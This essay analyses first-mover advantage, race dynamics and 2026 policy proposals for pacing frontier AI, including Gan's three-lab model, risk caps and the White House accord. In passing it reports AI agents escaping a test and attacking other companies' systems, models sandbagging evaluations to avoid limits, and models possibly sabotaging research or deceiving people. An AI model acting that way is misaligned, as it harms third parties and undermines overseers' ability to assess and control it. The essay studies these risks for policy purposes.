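Pre-emption makes sense only if the first firm keeps its advantage, and the record of market pioneers is poor. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and their average market share was much lower than other researchers had reported. The firms that led the market early on, which had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, did much better in the long run.

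The way earlier studies collected their data partly explains why they found that pioneers did well. They left out companies that had not survived, including failed pioneers. They also relied on one person at each company to describe its history, and people at successful companies are more likely to remember their company as the first. Tellis and Golder later extended their work to 66 markets, and in a summary on the website MarketingProfs they blamed the belief in being first for leading companies to rush out unfinished and flawed products.

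Golder and Tellis's evidence also has weaknesses. Early leaders had by definition already succeeded, so their later success is unsurprising, and most late entrants never lead a market. The results also depend on how the market is defined. Golder and Tellis classed Xerox as a follower in copiers, but it was the pioneer in plain-paper copiers. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that the first firm usually wins, but it does not show that being late improves a firm's chances.

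A race can start even if there is no lasting advantage, because managers only have to believe that there is one and that their rivals believe it too.

### When the harm falls on other people

A firm that follows the investment rule counts only its own losses. Suppose a new technology would bring $10 billion a year in benefits if every firm used it, but has a 10 percent chance of causing $200 billion of damage in its first year. The expected damage is $20 billion, so society should wait a year if it can find out in that time whether the technology is safe. If the firms that sell it would receive all the benefits but pay for only a quarter of the damage, they expect to gain $10 billion and lose $5 billion, so they go ahead. The $15 billion of expected damage they ignore is the externality.

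In a 2024 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about a technology's dangers over time. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster if the dangers turn out to be small. If the damage grows in proportion to how productive the technology is, faster technical progress can call for slower adoption, because there is more to lose. Firms that do not bear all the damage adopt too quickly.

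Joshua Gans, another economist, pointed out in 2025 that this conclusion depends on how people learn. If the dangers appear only when people use the technology, a year's delay costs $10 billion in benefits without revealing any dangers. Faster adoption would expose the problems sooner, as it did with XCON. Adopting quickly is safer if firms can withdraw the technology when something goes wrong, although withdrawal does not undo an injury like the one in San Francisco.

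A small trial can be a sensible compromise. If the firms let 5 percent of customers use the technology for a year, the benefits are $0.5 billion and the expected damage falls to $1 billion, assuming damage is proportional to use. Society then loses an expected $0.5 billion on balance to find out whether the technology is safe. The trial is worse than waiting if the answer would become clear with time alone, and much better if it would not. The trial also won't reveal a danger that appears only at full scale.

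*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A firm can expand a technology but never shrink it, and it gains more from success or loses less from failure than society does. The firm may also know more than the regulator. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's total expansion at each date, which changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and charges the firm nothing as long as it stays below the cap.

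This works because the firm is more willing to gamble than society is. If it goes slower than the cap, it has probably learned something bad, and the slower pace is better for society too. If it goes as fast as the cap allows, the result is what the regulator would have chosen anyway. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, and that this is the only such policy the regulator would never want to abandon halfway.

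A guarantee for the worst case is not necessarily the best policy on average, though. The model also has only one firm, and so no race, and it assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap and where. In hindsight, they consider the 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause large experiments premature, because continued scaling has since taught people a lot without causing significant harm.

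### A race between three AI labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines the prize for being first with the hazard externality. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research (work on stronger models). A catastrophe that starts at any lab wipes out the future profits of all three. Going slower gives safety research time to make later models less dangerous, but it also means living longer with the dangerous models that already exist.

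The result depends heavily on the inputs, and Gan presents them as an illustrative scenario rather than as estimates.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | The AI Futures Project's worked example |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | The same example |
| Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause | 40% | The example's figure for a different policy, which Gan applies to a pause |
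| Use of computing power at full speed | 50% capability research, 5% safety research, 45% customers | Assumed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner | 50% | Assumed |
| Interest rate | 3% a year | Assumed |
| Effect of a one-year lead | Multiplies the odds of beating a rival by 2.5 | Chosen so that racing labs put 50% into capability research |

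The 18 months are therefore an assumption. Gan calculates that the same labs would take 69 months under a common rule that set one research share for all of them, chosen to maximise their joint profits.

The difference comes from what each lab counts when deciding whether to wait another month. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, in which 0.01 is roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe when the risk is small. Under a common rule, the labs lose only a month's interest by waiting, or 0.25 percent, so they wait whenever another month cuts the hazard by more than 0.0025. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest, so it needs a cut three times as large, 0.0075. Waiting also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which raises the required cut by another 0.075. The racing lab therefore waits only if a month cuts the hazard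 by about 0.083, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

Gan's main results are below. The figures of 16 and 20 months follow from the formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Every lab puts 25% into safety research, and they still race | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
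| One lab slows to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 20 months at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs compete, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 69 months are hard to take literally, because labs that put 0.06 percent of their computing power into research can finish only if total computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in that time. That is faster growth than Epoch AI has estimated for sales of AI chips, and companies that had almost stopped developing new models would have less reason to buy so many. The rule that allows at most a year's delay is easier to imagine, but it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

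These results also depend on the level of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule still reduces it to about 4 percent, but a racing lab's standard for accepting delay is about 7 times as strict as the common rule's, rather than 33 times. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition in the model makes labs put half their computing power into research. Surveys of AI researchers give a median chance of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys are not about a fast takeoff, which Gan expects to be more dangerous, but someone who accepts their figure cannot use this model to explain why labs would put half their computing power into research.

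The gain from being first is just as uncertain. If a lead mattered half as much as Gan assumes, the race would take about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. The history of market pioneers therefore matters for safety, because labs that doubted the value of a lead would slow down without any agreement. It would also help if each lab took into account all the danger its own research adds. In the model, this reduces the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent even though the labs still compete for the prize. A liability law would aim at the same effect, but no company could pay for a catastrophe of this size.

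Fewer competitors would also slow the race, which would take about 28 months with two labs and less than 15 with four. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice labs would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign competitors would read whatever they published.

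If a single lab slows to 0.06 percent, the others slow down only part of the way, and the danger falls by only 27 percent as much as it would under a common rule. The lab's own chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty. By the same formula, a lab that arrived six weeks late would still have a 31 percent chance, so Anthropic's decision to postpone training by about that long need not have hurt its chances much. But such a short delay by one lab would also do little to reduce the danger.

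Audits alone do not slow the race in Gan's model, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. The same reasoning applies to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety research. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, although the labs also race faster. If audits made safety research more productive instead, the labs would speed up and cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

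The model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up. Labs in it put 25 percent of their computing power into safety research and 75 percent into capability research, which leaves none for serving customers. Customer payments do not count in the model, but a real company needs that income. Gan also does not model how well auditors do their work, or what would happen if they could stop a training run, which would let them limit speed.

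## Proposals to pace frontier AI, tested against the cases

A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals without making the race much safer. Most of the 2026 proposals would therefore have a government, or all the leading companies together, set the pace, though only some of these proposals would slow development.

### From an open letter to three bills

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing automated AI development. Willison (2026) reported a few days later that it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. According to Nolan, the signers wanted the tools in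 case a slowdown ever became necessary, so people who disagreed about whether one was needed yet could sign the same letter.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by competing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off cooperating. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and usually a supporter of fast development, said companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

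The AI Futures Project turned the idea into four options in August.

| Option | What companies would have to do | How outsiders would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop improving frontier models and use all computing power to serve customers | Auditors confirm that nobody is training new models | Only a stopgap; companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Give, for example, 70% to customers and 25% to safety research | Auditors check the shares, and companies publish the safety work | Gains most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak |
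| Older models only | Automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors review what the models are doing | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Keep the risk of existential catastrophe below, for example, 1% a month per company | Independent assessors with employees' access estimate the risk | Assessors may be wrong or give in to pressure |

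The group would start with the simplest option and work towards the risk cap, with either the minimum shares or the older models as an intermediate step. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models stronger, and the publishing rule solves this problem. If a company had to publish everything it did with the reserved computing power, any research it hid there to make its models stronger would help its rivals as much as itself.

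If three companies each ran exactly the 1 percent monthly risk that the limit allows, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42 percent after 18 months and 60 percent after 30. The AI Futures Project admits that the threshold is enormously high and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. A 1 percent monthly risk, spread over the hours of the month, is about 14,000 times higher.

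Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September, two months after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test and attacked other companies' systems. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do for government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and in October agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

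In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. These assessments would cover the stages before release, when much of the danger may arise.

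Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a company finished a new frontier model every six months, 14 days would be 8 percent of that time, and 60 to 90 days would be a third to a half. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so either wait would slow progress by less than its share of the six months.

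The White House accord of 29 September does not limit how fast companies develop AI. President Donald Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord creates no legal duties. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called it morally binding and his adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei called it only "a start".

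Congress is considering three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford described in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harmed third parties in unintended ways. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To become law, any of the three would normally need the signature of Trump, who has said that AI companies should police themselves.

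### What a risk cap with a deadline would cost

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a regulator could promise to both cap the monthly risk and limit the delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so Gan requires every advance to arrive at most 12 months late. In this model, as in Gan's model of the race between labs, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

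Without any safety research, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. If a lab put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction about 17 months. The lab has 30 months, so the two promises look compatible if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. At half that productivity, the same work would take 34 months, and the lab could not keep both promises under any rule. Keeping both requires at least 57 percent of the assumed productivity, and a real lab would need more because it also has to develop the models.

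Gan describes a plan that works at 69 percent. The lab does only safety research for a year, while its computing power quadruples. A lab with 100,000 chips that would have used 50,000 for capability research has 400,000 a year later, so the same 50,000 are only an eighth of the total. It can then carry out the development it would have done at full speed, exactly a year late, and put the remaining chips into safety research.

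| Plan | Safety productivity needed (assumed value = 1) | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% | None | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% | 100% |
| Cheapest plan of this type if productivity is at least 1 | 1 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

The second plan serves no customers for 30 months. The cheapest plan shortens the safety-only period to 7.5 months and then gives customers 39 percent of the computing power.

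Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. Gan derived the assumed productivity of that research from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a risk cap would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent, so the table shows what that judgement implies but is not evidence for it. The model also assumes that labs obey the rules and that assessors can measure the risk.

Whether slowing down reduces risk depends heavily on how productive safety research is. If the research achieved nothing, fixed shares of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people would spend longer with dangerous models. Restricting labs to older models would raise it by about 17 points. If research is disappointing but not useless, fixed shares still deliver the models on schedule, but at a higher risk. A risk cap controls the monthly risk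 as long as the current model is not already too dangerous, but the delay grows to 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A government afraid of losing its lead would probably abandon the cap long before then.

### Proving one site before building more

Webvan planned to judge its first warehouse after five quarters but did not wait for the result. The closest equivalent in frontier AI is a model that a company has trained but not yet sold or used in its own research. A waiting period and a risk assessment at that point would give people time to examine the model. Fourteen days is very short for this, and the AI Futures Project's nine months is closer to the length of Webvan's planned test.

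A test is useful only if it resembles the real job. DEC's trial of XCON, for example, covered 50 orders and missed most of the problems that appeared in the factory. AI companies could also train a model to do badly on tests to avoid stricter limits. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which would bring out a hidden ability, and by using AI auditors to check the company's research records. Tests can also be dangerous, because an AI agent that escapes from one can attack strangers, whereas Webvan's first warehouse could lose money for a year without harming anybody in another city.

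The lesson applies more easily to the pacing rules. The AI Futures Project wants the government and the companies to pilot all of its options, beginning with a minimum share for safety research. It suggests starting at about 5 percent, so that little would be lost even if companies used the whole share to make models stronger, and raising it to 25 percent once the system produced useful safety work. Toyota expanded its automated cells in a similar way. But companies that tolerate a 5 percent rule may try much harder to evade a 25 percent one, so the pilot would give little evidence of how well auditors could enforce the full rule.

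Time is also short. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, and they favor aggressive pacing from then on. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, after the earliest of those dates. GM made the same timing mistake on a smaller scale when it opened its robot factory three years before the press described its test plant.

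### Keeping the commitment reversible

GM could not return its robots, and few other companies had a use for Webvan's warehouses. An AI company's chips are more flexible, because they can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. A pause in development would not leave a data center idle if customers wanted the extra capacity. Gan assumes that companies now use 45 percent of their computing power for customers. Raising this share to 70 percent would increase the supply to customers by more than half, so companies might have to cut prices to sell it.

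Other steps are hard to undo. A company cannot get a model's weights back once thieves have copied them. A model that helps build its successor could pass on its faults, and the AI Futures Project worries that a capable model might sabotage the research or give the next model its own goals. Allowing only older models in research would postpone that danger. Companies would then probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, so outsiders could find some of the faults first.

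Promises to investors can also make a company reluctant to stop, as Webvan's did. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its shares briefly fell below the offer price later that month. But they rose about 8 percent on the morning Amodei announced the delay to the next model, according to The Straits Times. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors will always punish caution.

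Pacing rules need to be reversible too. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. But unused computing power can build up during a pause and allow very fast development afterwards, a risk that worries the group most after a long international agreement. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab then spends less time at each dangerous level. That result assumes that an advance is no more dangerous when a lab makes it quickly, which people who worry about rapid development after a pause doubt.

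### Reporting failures

Cruise lost its permits largely because it did not tell regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian. An evaluator embedded at the company with an employee's access would probably have known within hours. Such evaluators, which Amodei, the AI Futures Project and the SAFE AI Act support, would therefore address the main weakness in how regulators supervised Cruise.

The accord is much weaker on this point. Outside auditors would report to a committee of the company's own board, and companies would not have to publish the results. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House also does not plan to publish its framework for pre-release testing of frontier models. Without it, the public cannot tell whether a model passed a hard test or an easy one.

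Anthropic proposed stricter rules in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, companies would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. The rules would also protect whistleblowers, punish false statements and assign evaluators to companies so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says California and New York already require companies to publish test results and safety frameworks, but not regular risk reports. Fifteen days is generous compared with the one day Cruise had to report its 2023 crash to NHTSA, though understanding what an AI agent has done may take longer than understanding a crash.

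Requiring approval can make companies more secretive, as it probably did at Cruise. A company waiting for a licence under the MONITOR Act would have good reason to keep quiet about faults. So would a company under the risk cap, since every fault it admitted could raise its estimated risk and slow it down. Laws like these therefore have a greater need than voluntary schemes for inspectors inside the company and penalties for concealment.

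Warnings also have to reach people who will act on them. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into other companies' systems. Evaluators who work beside the same engineers for years may come to accept risky habits as normal, so companies should probably rotate the evaluators.

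### Letting the complements catch up

Pacing is meant to give safety methods time to catch up, so this lesson fits the proposals best. But the owners of old factories gained little from electricity by waiting, because they had to redesign their buildings and their work. Similarly, in Gan's scenario, if a lab pauses and sends all its computing power to customers, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed, because the lab learns only from the models it already runs. If the lab instead moves its capability research budget into safety research, safety knowledge grows more than twice as fast as usual.

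Amodei uses the same reasoning to explain why he supports slowing down now but did not support a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought researchers would have learned little from a pause about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible, but he is guessing that safety research has become productive, and nobody has measured whether it has.

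Anthropic's recent changes show that a company can move resources quickly. According to Constantin, it transferred dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures measure effort, but they don't show how many problems remain or whether the next model will be safer.

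Safety knowledge may also go out of date, as XCON's rules did. If half of what researchers learn stops being useful as models become more capable, Gan's year of safety research followed by catch-up would need higher productivity than assumed to keep both promises. A later pause can then be better, especially if stronger models make safety research easier. In one version of the scenario, where safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to start a 12-month pause is the tenth month, which leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe. Starting at once leaves a 30 percent chance, so even in those conditions an early pause would add only three percentage points of risk.

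### Where the comparison breaks down

Webvan, the expert-system vendors and the American robot makers had too few customers, and they eventually ran short of money and had to stop or shrink. Frontier AI companies are in a different position. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row when it prepared to sell shares. A company whose product sells can use the income to go faster, so lack of demand is unlikely to stop it before a safety problem appears.

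AI also improves much faster than the machines in the older cases. The robots at Hamtramck took years to become useful, but METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A weakness that justifies waiting in spring may be gone by autumn, and a new danger may have appeared by then, so rules that name particular tests or model sizes would need constant revision.

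The most important difference between these cases and frontier AI is who bears the harm. GM and former Webvan employees could learn from failure because the damage was limited, but nobody could correct a mistake that permanently disempowered humanity. Smaller AI disasters would also harm some people who never invested in the companies or used their products, as the Cruise crash did.

The business cases are good evidence of how organisations behave under pressure to expand, but not of how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks the AI Futures Project's 75 percent estimate is far too high can accept every lesson about Webvan and still oppose a risk cap. The cases are also mostly about deploying machines, while the proposals are mostly about building them.

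### Objections to pacing

The most common objection is that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely, because Chinese developers rely partly on American discoveries and on training their models with the outputs of American ones. It adds that American companies are too poorly protected to keep their best models from foreign spies, so racing might hand those models to China. It also hopes China might slow down too, for its own safety.

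This reply is reasonable, but the estimate comes from a group that supports pacing, and the country can use up its lead only once. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months, so companies that slowed too early could have no time left when the danger was greatest. A longer slowdown would require an agreement with China. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but in early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

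Delay would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, mentions that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived. Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of the trade-off, assuming that a catastrophe would end all AI services and ignoring everything else it would destroy. Full speed has a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so on average it delivers 25 percent of the possible value over five years. The plan that gives up 13 percent of services has a 92 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so it delivers 80 percent.

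The answer changes if AI is less dangerous. If each plan still reduced the danger in the same proportion, the plan that costs 13 percent would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were above about 14 percent. The threshold for the plan that costs 4.1 percent would be about 4 percent. In surveys, AI researchers typically put the chance at 5 to 10 percent, which is between the two thresholds. Counting the lives lost in a catastrophe would make the thresholds much lower, while counting the patients who died waiting for cures would raise them. People who accept the same estimate of the danger can therefore disagree about how much delay it justifies.

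Karpf doubts that Amodei should set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and a shared limit on pace can protect the leader. Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably, which may mean that the worry is widespread, or only that large companies like to help write their own rules.

Anthropic's conduct supports both readings. It delayed its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models, at some cost to itself, but its waiting period was far shorter than the one its chief executive recommended for such rules. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse and mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Outside evaluators and a public regulator would address much of that objection, but the accord does not because it leaves the companies in charge.

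Finally, a government may regulate before it knows what to regulate. This objection is strongest against the 1 percent cap, because nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the risk. METR's published report on the companies' risks contains no numerical estimates, but the cap would require assessors to produce them regularly for every company. Overestimates would stop useful work, and underestimates would give false reassurance.

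Supporters reply that waiting for certainty is also risky. The AI Futures Project points out that AI may pass more dangerous milestones before experts agree that it has automated software engineering. In June, Amodei wrote that safety advocates had long focused on measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, and that these were not enough. Incident reports, embedded evaluators and a small pilot of the safety share are harder to criticize as premature. They are a small burden compared with a halt, and would produce some of the missing evidence about the risk and about how useful safety research is.
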